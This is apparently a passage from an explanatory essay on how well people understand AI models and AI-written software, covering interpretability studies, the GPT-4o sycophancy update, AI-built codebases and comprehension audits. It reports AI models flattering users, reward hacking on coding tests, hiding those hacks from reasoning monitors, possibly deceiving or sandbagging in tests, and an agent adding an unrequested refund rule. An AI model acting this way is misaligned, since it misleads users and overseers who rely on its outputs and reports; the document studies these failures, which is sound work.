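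In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that it got there in two steps, with Dallas activating Texas, and Texas and "capital" together activating Austin. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated alongside these steps.

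The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers had to test the explanation on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". These tests are convincing because the researchers changed one step and got the answer their explanation predicted.

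They used the same approach on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line, which it ended with that word. Suppressing these features at that point changed how likely the line was to end in "rabbit", but suppressing them later had no effect. Claude had therefore in effect chosen a rhyme in advance, although it produces text one token at a time. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

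Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, what they learned covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts were not a random sample of what people ask Claude, so the result doesn't show that researchers understand a quarter of its behaviour.

Other percentages from this work look better but measure different things. In a smaller test model, the imitation chose the same next token as the original for 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. On one measure, named features accounted for 80% of the influences in a graph the researchers chose as representative, and the rest came from errors that nobody could interpret. A stricter measure, which gives higher scores to complete explanations, gave 61% for the same graph. An imitation can also reach the right answer through a different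 computation from the original's. When the researchers altered features in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged widely over many layers.

The method fails on some questions. Language models use a mechanism called attention to select the earlier words that matter at each point, and the graphs do not explain how it selects them. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it picked option B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had recognized 1945 as the right year. Claude also refused a request for malicious software in which the words were misspelled by scrambling their letters. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of errors, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

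People also misread the features. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. From examples of ordinary text, the researchers had labelled one feature "sums ending in 5", but it responded to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They could correct the mistake because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they could see which ones activated the feature. Nobody can list every request that a model ought to refuse, so a similar mistake about a refusal feature could easily go unnoticed.

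Outside researchers can now test the approach on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces free software for models whose weights anyone can download, and says the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

In 2026 more researchers began using knowledge of a model's internals to monitor it. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, counts 11 papers on explaining models in 2026, up from 2 in 2025. Some of these papers use probes, small programs trained to recognize a particular pattern of activity, to track which concepts are active while a model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, cites an Anthropic paper proposing that the concepts a model can put into words form a "global workspace", psychologists' term for information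 that many processes in the mind can share.

In a commentary on Claude Mythos Preview, the blogger akulakov describes emotion probes that researchers used during training. Activity associated with desperation rose before the model started to cheat on a task and fell once the cheat worked. A developer could use such a signal as a warning, but the timing doesn't prove that the activity causes the cheating. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the activity, as they did with the Texas features, and see whether the model cheated less. Probes like these can catch a problem without helping anyone explain much more of the model's behaviour.

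### Predictable averages

Developers can forecast some things about a network before they train it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's average error, or loss, falls smoothly as the model grows, if it has enough data and computing power. The loss is high when the model gives the right token a low probability. It was proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of weights, so ten times as many weights reduced it by about 16%. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would give it about 31% after that reduction. OpenAI later forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

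Researchers can make a forecast like this without knowing what the network has learned, just as a life insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. But the forecast covers only the average. Nanda and colleagues cite research in which language models' loss fell smoothly with size while their scores on many particular tests jumped suddenly. In another study they cite, some models started exploiting flaws in their reward when they were made just 30% larger. Even a serious fault barely changes the average loss if it appears in only one conversation in 10,000.

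Developers therefore directly test the behaviour they care about. If a bank uses a network to read the amounts on cheques, its staff can read a random sample themselves and count the network's mistakes. This works because each cheque has a clear right answer that people can find without the network. As long as next month's cheques look like this month's, the count is good evidence of how well the network will read them, even though nobody knows how it recognizes a seven.

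Testing a chatbot is harder. People ask it almost anything, and there is often no single right answer. As with the flight-planning system, a clean test record doesn't rule out rare failures. A chatbot that completes 3,000 test conversations without a serious fault could still produce nearly 1,000 such faults a day if it has a million conversations a day. Testers also have to be able to recognize a fault.

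### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate feeling hungry and dizzy. ChatGPT wrote them, and one began "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

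The update had generally looked good in OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI relied on the test scores and A/B results over the experts' impressions and released the update, and it later called this the wrong decision.

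The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone. The update made more use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

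OpenAI based this explanation on what it knew about the training, and called it an early assessment. It did not trace the sycophancy to anything inside the network. A stronger test would have been to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, to see when the sycophancy disappeared, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

The A/B test was a poor independent check because it measured much the same thing the new reward had encouraged. If people click thumbs up for flattery, training on those clicks produces more flattery, and a test that counts clicks then shows an improvement. The experts' impressions were less precise but did not depend on the clicks.

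OpenAI could stop most of the harm without understanding the fault. On Sunday evening it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain versions early. The new tests will catch this fault if it comes back, but OpenAI acknowledged that its tests won't catch everything.

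### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. If the model mentions this in its reasoning, a monitor can catch it.

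*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google had not used the run for any released model, but it examined the records to see the penalty's effects. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

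Suppose the model used 100 hacks at the start and left 11 of them unmentioned. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, it used about 126 at the end and left 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, although the model was hacking more and hiding it more often.

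Google found this by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is better evidence of the cause than OpenAI had for sycophancy, because the comparison separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of training in general. But it compares only two small runs, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

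This discovery did not require looking inside the network, but it weakens one of the easiest ways to find out what a model is doing, which is to read its written reasoning. That reasoning is useful evidence only while the model has no incentive to leave things out. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for it existed yet.

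### Whether behaviour is enough

Amodei thinks it is basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. One reason is that asking a model whether it is honest, or watching how it acts in a test, may provide some evidence, but a deceptive model would also try to pass. The blogger nostalgebraist similarly complained that the test results in Anthropic's report on Claude 4 might have looked the same if the model had been deceptive.

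Amodei also mentions more ordinary problems caused by this ignorance. Developers discover ways of tricking a model into giving dangerous answers only by trying them, so they can't tell how many remain. In some fields, such as deciding who gets a mortgage, the law requires an explanation that a network's owners can't supply. Amodei hoped for a kind of brain scan that would show whether a model had tendencies such as lying or seeking power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, though Amodei himself bet that a dependable scan would take five to ten years. Anthropic hopes to profit from selling models that can explain their decisions, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

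Arguments for relying on behaviour often start with medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Regulators approve a drug mainly because patients who receive it in trials do better than similar patients who don't. They don't require a known mechanism, and patients would be worse off if they did. Such examples also count against Amodei's claim that ignorance on this scale is essentially unprecedented in technology, as does Fogbank, which worked without anyone knowing why. Language models are unusual in how many different things they do that nobody can explain.

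The comparison with medicine is a good defence of relying on tests in general, but it is weaker for language models for three reasons. A drug stays the same for years, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Trials of a new drug usually take years, while the sycophantic update reached everyone after a much shorter check. Finally, a model, unlike a pill, might behave differently in a trial if its input contains signs that it is being tested.

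Medicine also shows the danger of tests that leave out some of the people affected. In the late 1950s, doctors in many countries gave pregnant women thalidomide, which had not been properly tested for effects on unborn children, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Doctors and regulators withdrew the drug in the early 1960s because of the pattern of injuries, before anyone knew the mechanism, and later made testing stricter. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it does much of this damage until 2010. Better tests of the drug's effects would have prevented much of the harm, though someone who had understood the mechanism would have known which test to run.

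Software has some advantages over drugs. Engineers can run the same model on the same input thousands of times, alter one feature and restore it, and withdraw a bad version within a day. Developers also don't need to know a model's intentions if they can show that it cannot do serious harm in secret. This argument is strong for less capable models but becomes less convincing as models improve, and it assumes that the model did not deliberately do badly in the tests.

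Behavioural evidence is weakest when somebody changes the model. *From Interpretability to Control* reports research in which models passed every safety test, then became severely misaligned (behaving in ways their developers would not want) after a single harmless-looking adjustment to their weights. The danger was greater in larger models. A company that adjusts a tested model for a customer therefore has to test it again, and would benefit from a way to see what the adjustment changed inside the model.

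Interpretability could help here well before anyone understands a whole model. Amodei describes an exercise where one team at Anthropic secretly gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. The successful teams could also search the training data, so how much the tools contributed is unclear. But planting known faults is a sensible way to measure how often the tools miss one.

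Developers would also have to avoid training a model to pass the scan. If they penalized a feature associated with deception, the model might become honest, or it might deceive people through features nobody has labelled. Google's penalty had a similar effect on written reasoning.

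## Software written and maintained by AI

Nobody can read a language model's reasons in its weights, but the programs it writes are ordinary code that an engineer can read line by line and run any part of separately. If nobody in an organization understands such a program, it is usually because nobody has taken the time. AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, now write code much faster than people can read it, so organizations have to decide how much of it to read.

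### A million lines that no person typed

In August 2025 a few engineers at OpenAI began a new product under the rule that no person would write any of its code. Codex, the company's coding agent, would write everything, including the tests, the documentation and the team's own tools. Five months later, according to *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), the product had about a million lines of code, the team had grown from three engineers to seven, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

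An engineer on this team describes a task, and Codex writes a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Codex reviews the change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they have no more objections. It often merges the change into the product without further help. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing.

Reading all the code would have left the engineers little time for other work. Codex produced the million lines in about 1,500 pull requests, or nearly 700 lines each. Each engineer got through 3.5 pull requests a day, or about 2,300 lines. Reading those at ten seconds a line would take about six and a half hours.

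The engineers instead restricted the code's structure. They divided each area of the product into six layers, from definitions of data to the screens that users see, and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as logging in, must enter through a single interface. Linters, which are programs that check code without running it, reject any change that breaks these rules. Codex also wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem.

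Such rules limit which parts can affect each other, so there are fewer interactions to understand. They also keep the engineers' general picture of the product true of code they have never read. But a linter checks only structure. It could confirm that an invoice screen gets its figures through the right layer, but not that the figures are right. The team relies on trying out the product and on tests to check that results are correct, and the tests are a weaker check because Codex writes them too.

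The team also had to write down much more than programmers usually do. Codex can use only what is in the project's files, so it can't use an agreement that engineers reached in a chat. They first put all their guidance into one long file, which soon went out of date and left Codex less room for the task. They replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to design documents, plans and records of decisions. One agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. Naur doubted that documents could ever hold a program's theory, and this project will test that view unusually directly.

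Codex tended to copy patterns in the existing code, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the code. Then they wrote down their principles and had agents look for violations every day. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well the design of such a system will stay coherent over several years.

OpenAI sells Codex, and the article gives no figures for faults or outages. The team also works in favourable conditions. Its users are mostly colleagues, and it lets changes through quickly because it finds that waiting wastes more time than correcting mistakes. This is sensible if people notice faults soon and can undo their effects. It would have been a bad policy for Horizon, because its faults looked like missing cash.

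### A compiler with another compiler to check it

In February 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked with even less supervision but had much better tests. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. Carlini set the goal and some of the design, then left each agent to choose its next task. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, so that two agents would not do the same work. The compiler came to 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000.

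Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. An agent works to pass whatever tests it is given, so a poor test leads it to solve the wrong problem. Programmers have been writing collections of test programs for C compilers for decades, and the agents' compiler eventually passed 99% of the tests in most of them. It could also compile well-known programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom.

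The agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux. The earlier tests had been independent, so each agent could work on a different failure. But Linux is one program, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this with GCC, the established free compiler. A script compiled a random selection of the Linux files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting system worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were fine. If it failed, the script moved some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Halving the number of possible files each time is enough to find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten rounds. With this method, each agent could work on a different file.

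Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and not when it had compiled just one of them. Finding these pairs took a further search through combinations of files. Neither search required anyone to understand the compiler, because GCC could compile a version of every file that was known to work.

The compiler eventually built a working Linux for three kinds of processor, but the agents then made little progress. Near the end, new features and repairs often broke things that already worked, and Carlini had to add stricter automatic tests. The machine code the compiler produced was slower than GCC's, even with all GCC optimizations turned off. Linux allows 32 kilobytes of code for one early stage of starting a PC, and the compiler produced more than 60. The agents never solved this, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage. Carlini tried hard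 to fix several of these shortcomings and mostly failed.

These were the limits of one model. Earlier versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but could not compile any big project, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But an organization whose program has grown beyond what its current model can maintain can't always wait for the next one. If a repair is urgent and the agents keep breaking other parts of the program, a person has to learn the code under pressure.

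That may be easier for a compiler than for most programs. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, describes a review of the code by Chris Lattner, the creator of LLVM, less than three weeks after Carlini's article. Lattner was generally impressed, and concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI writes the code. An expert could assess the program quickly because compilers are familiar software and C has a published standard. A company's billing system has no such standard, and no other system does exactly the same job.

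Carlini came away excited but uneasy. Carlini thinks a program that passes its tests is rarely finished, though it is easy to assume that it is. Having worked as a penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their systems, Carlini worried about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

### Twice the output, less human review

Both projects started from nothing and had AI specialists in charge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ordinary case, a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's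 label for work created by AI.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't raise the count by cutting work into smaller pieces.

Other things at the company changed over the same months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. By their main estimate, AI had raised a developer's output by about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older projects, and the 12% increase could have been due to chance.

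The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing code rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the other human reviews were approvals without a comment.

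For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review and about 39 had written comments. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100. About 99 of these had no human review, a roughly ninefold increase, and about 65 had written comments. Reviewers were doing more careful work than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code. Review also used to be a second reading, after the author's own. If the author only skimmed what an agent wrote, a pull request without human review may never have been read properly by anyone.

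The main evidence that quality held up is that a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests were reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

Reverts are an incomplete measure of quality, because a fault leads to one only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing the fault. Horizon's duplicate cash deliveries went unnoticed for five years. AI makes repairs easier, so teams may now repair faults where they would once have reverted the change, and the revert rate could then fall even if faults became more common. Bug fixes at this company did grow faster than other work. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the estimated number per developer was 2.6 times what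 it had been, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes were for old faults or for ones in the new AI-written code.

A revert rate also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the code. A team can lose its understanding of a working program and run into trouble only when the program has to change. He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and write that they can't rule out more defects, more outages or worse maintainability.

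### Authors who cannot explain their changes

Code reviewers sometimes find that an author cannot explain a change. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 24% said that at least half the time they met an author who could not explain or justify a change. 49% thought this happened more often than before AI-assisted writing, and 26% thought it happened less often. One reviewer said that authors, when asked why they had done something, answered that the AI did it and they had left it like that.

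Nearly half of reviewers (47%) also felt more often that they had reviewed less carefully than they wanted to, while 19% felt this less often. One interviewee had lost the patience to read line by line. Only about 9% of the developers invited gave usable answers, and people annoyed by AI-written code may have been more likely to reply. But the answers were not all negative, which makes them more credible. Most respondents who used AI in review thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews.

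One interviewee recalled an AI-written change to an email product that fixed the reported problem but contained a second fault, which would have affected how people viewed their mail about 99% of the time. The team noticed the fault only after the change was merged into the main code. Changes like this can pass every test, and only someone who knows the rest of the product is likely to see the harm. Other interviewees described constant patches and small regressions, where features that used to work stopped working.

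To tell whether AI makes software less reliable, we would need to compare the number of serious faults per change in AI-written and human-written changes of similar difficulty, over long enough for hidden faults to appear. A longer list of incidents would not be enough, because if AI writes 90% of an organization's changes, most of its faults will come from those changes even if AI makes no more mistakes per change than people do.

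Some organizations have decided that people should not review code at all. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to agents at the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". At the other extreme, the makers of Debian, a version of Linux, require human review of every change. StrongDM's policy removes a slow step, but also one of the main ways a second person comes to know a piece of code. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 43% agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed.

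### Experiments on prompted code

Programmers have always used code they did not write, and a person who directs an agent may still learn a lot about the result. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured the difference in understanding with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person solved one small task by hand, solved another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, convert percentages to grades, and calculate an invoice. The researchers rotated which task went with which method.

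They then planted errors in each program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and, without warning, asked people to find them.

| How the person had met the code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced it with an AI chat | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Had never seen it | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People searched handwritten code for errors 20% faster and found 11% more of them. Each program had only four planted errors, so this meant finding about a third of an error more per person. AI had also saved people about ten minutes of programming, while they spent only an extra half-minute looking for errors. The loss of understanding therefore did little harm on tasks this small, but it would matter more if the missed error were serious.

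The handwritten code's advantage came partly from memory. People reported that they had simply remembered the original for 59% of the errors they found in the handwritten code, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. This advantage might be smaller after six months, as memories fade. But someone who has designed a solution may remember the reasons for it longer than the exact symbols, and this test would hardly have measured memory of the reasons.

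Chat users who copied the task description into their prompts and kept most of the generated code were much slower to find errors than other chat users. The chat tool was outdated by 2026. It ran a fairly small model and could not edit files, so people had to handle the code more than they would with an agent.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses. Half the students had an AI agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that gave only general help and snippets of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own programs without looking at the code, such as which functions it contained or what would happen if a certain line changed.

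Students who used the agent finished the game faster and met more of the requirements than those who used the chatbot, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user did better than almost 80% of the agent users. The agent users agreed less strongly that they understood their code, but most still preferred working with the agent.

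All the students then had to extend their own game by adding a new way to win, colouring the symbols and building a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, because the agent users' better starting code roughly made up for their weaker understanding of it. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. So a team that receives good code from an agent may be no worse at extending it for a while, even though it understands the code less.

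The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026. The students worked for less than an hour on a task they would never return to, so they had little reason to study the result. Professionals who expect to be held responsible for a program may take more care, though a deadline can make them less careful.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who use AI for unfamiliar work learn the skills it involves. They randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without AI while using a programming library that was new to them. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on a later quiz and the other group 67%, with the biggest gap on debugging questions. The AI group was about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily have been chance. This result is about general skills needed to check any code, whereas Balepur and colleagues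 tested knowledge of one particular program.

Alakmeh and colleagues, whose study Oertel and colleagues summarize, found no major difference in comprehension between developers who worked with AI and those who worked without it. The study had only 21 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also found that developers who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to explain the code or apply what they had learned to other work.

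The experiments consistently show that people who hand over most of the thinking end up knowing less. The average loss varies between experiments and probably depends on the tool and how people use it. The experiments also measure individuals, whereas an organization can manage with programmers who each know only some of its code, as long as each part has someone who knows it. When programmers write code by hand, at least one person knows each part at the time it is written, but when an agent writes it, there may be nobody who does.

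### Cognitive debt

The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey popularized the name "cognitive debt" for this problem in a February 2026 blog post. Her later article, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), distinguishes it from two related problems. Cognitive debt is in people, and it grows as a team loses its shared understanding of its software. Technical debt is in the code, for example a hasty design that makes later changes harder. Intent debt is in the records, when nobody has written down what the software is for and why it works as it does.

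Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, define cognitive debt more precisely as the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what their present or future work requires them to understand. By this definition, a team that understands nothing about a prototype it will delete tomorrow has no cognitive debt, while one that understands 90% of a payment system may have a lot if the next change involves the other 10%.

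The comparison with financial debt is only partly apt. A borrower knows how much is owed and when, but a team can't look up the size of its cognitive debt and may discover it during an emergency. The team can also escape the debt entirely if it never has to change the code, or if it can throw the code away and have an agent write it again. Easy rewriting is an advantage of AI, but it works only when the team has tests or a specification good enough to show that the new version does everything users relied on in the old one.

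Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources by practitioners, mostly articles and blog posts, from February 2025 to September 2026. Many of the writers describe the debt as hidden. The code works, the tests pass and the product ships, and the team discovers what it doesn't understand only when it has to explain or change something. One writes that a ten-minute repair becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Others describe engineers who avoid parts of a program they no longer trust, and teams where knowledge ends up with a few overworked colleagues.

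Some writers doubt that AI is to blame for cognitive debt. One calls it a human problem that AI amplifies, and another thinks it shows that a team's habits have broken down. People copied code they did not understand long before 2025, but one person can now add thousands of such lines in a day.

These sources are good evidence of what programmers worry about, but weak evidence of how common the problem is. People who blog about AI tend to have strong views on it. Many of the posts also respond to Storey, who co-wrote the review. The review aimed to describe the accounts, so it doesn't report how many sources made each point.

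He and colleagues, however, cite a controlled experiment in which developers took over code that others had written with AI help and had no more trouble extending it than extending code written without AI. This is consistent with the comprehension experiments, since people taking over a program have to learn it from scratch whoever wrote it. Using AI removes only the original author's advantage of already knowing the program, which an organization loses anyway when the author leaves.

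### Whether explanation on request is enough

An organization might not need anyone to understand its code in advance if an AI can explain any part of it within minutes. Engineers at large companies already answer many questions by searching the code instead of remembering it. An AI does this faster, remains available when employees leave, and can read a million lines of code, more than any new employee would get through. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 79% of respondents used AI to help them understand pull requests.

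If understanding consists of abilities, this argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose a payment fails, and an engineer who has never seen the code asks an AI for the cause. The AI identifies a line, the engineer changes it in a test copy, and the payment goes through. Together they have found the cause and made a repair, which is most of what the company would want from an expert. The important question is when this arrangement would fail. Whether the AI counts as a member of the organization only affects what we call the arrangement.

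Relying on the AI's explanations can fail if an explanation is wrong and nobody can tell. In the payment example, the test copy provides a check that doesn't depend on the AI. When an explanation is harder to test, someone has to know enough to judge it, and Shen and Tamkin found the biggest loss in the skills needed to see why code fails. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, six students who asked the agent to explain their project averaged about 64% on the questions, compared with 74% for nine students who wrote their prompts in technical terms. The two groups had done about equally well on an earlier test of web programming. These groups are tiny, and the six may have asked because they were already lost, but reading explanations did not bring them level with the others.

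The same mistake can also appear in everything the AI produces. An AI working from the false assumption that every customer has only one address may write code that stores one address, tests that use one, and an explanation that presents this as correct. Checking the work with a different company's model would help, as comparing two compilers does, unless similar training data gave both models the same assumption. A person who works with customers would notice the mistake at once, but only if the explanation mentioned addresses.

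An engineer who doesn't understand a program can still ask an AI to look for any input that would make it misbehave, and models have found old flaws in heavily tested software this way. This weakens another of the critics' arguments, that people who don't understand a program won't know what to ask. Knowing what to ask is harder when the program does something harmful that nobody has defined as misbehaviour.

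Dependence on a supplier is a more practical risk. One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complains that a skill that once needed only a keyboard and a text editor now requires a subscription. The supplier might raise its price, withdraw a model or suffer an outage on the day a customer's own system fails. An organization can reduce this risk by keeping a second model on its own machines. For ordinary software, depending on a supplier may be no worse than depending on one irreplaceable engineer.

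If nobody recorded why code was written a certain way, an AI can only guess the reason, as with the old pension program that rounded payments down. An agent's reasoning is also lost when its session ends, unless someone saves it. OpenAI's team stores its plans and decisions with the code so that an agent can look up the reasons. A program whose team does this consistently could have better records than most human-written programs ever had.

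But even perfect records can't include a reason that never existed. Requests in ordinary language leave many things open, and an agent fills them in with assumptions. Suppose a shop owner asks for a page where customers can request refunds, and the agent decides to refuse requests after 30 days. Two years later, a customer complains. An AI can find the rule, show that it works as written, and report that the original request did not mention a time limit. Newman and colleagues interviewed a reviewer who often found additions like this and would ask the author whether the team had meant to include them, and often the answer was no. Unlike in older software, where people had forgotten why somebody made a decision, no person made this one. The shop owner therefore has to choose a refund policy for the first time, after the program has been applying one for two years.

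## Auditing human understanding and other proposals for oversight

The shop owner finds out about the refund rule only because a customer complains. A company could find such gaps in understanding sooner by picking some of its software and asking the people responsible to explain it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that the leading AI companies do this. These companies use AI to build their next models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. An unnoticed flaw in the code that trains a model can end up in the model itself, where it is expensive to remove and may be impossible to detect.

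### An oral exam without AI

Each audit covers one "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or a finished experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.

The auditors would ideally come from outside the company but work inside it for months. They choose a contribution and study its code, records and results without telling the team. Then they call the team to a meeting at short notice and spend up to about 90 minutes asking what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and show a file, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They have to say if they learned something after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they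 understood when they approved it.

The audit requires three depths of understanding:

- **Deep understanding** of the design, of how the code behaves, and of the decisions the team made along the way.
- **Familiarity** with the main findings and how the team analysed its results.
- **Limited understanding** of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, where the team need not know more than the rest of the field.

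At least one team member must be able to answer each important question, so the understanding can be distributed across the team. The exemption for model internals is unavoidable, since interpretability researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model does. But because the audits test only whether people understand how they made the model, a company could pass every audit without knowing why its model deceives people.

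A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a minor gap by a deadline, or fail. A single critical gap fails the team. The company must then stop developing the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it, including internal releases, until the team shows that it has filled the gap. A unit that keeps failing loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The results must not count against anyone in a performance review, because people who fear for their careers would hide what they don't know.

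Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they generated with Claude Fable and then edited. In one, a team has built a program that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best resulting model. The team's leader says that the program leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be promoted. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every change and all the tests had passed.

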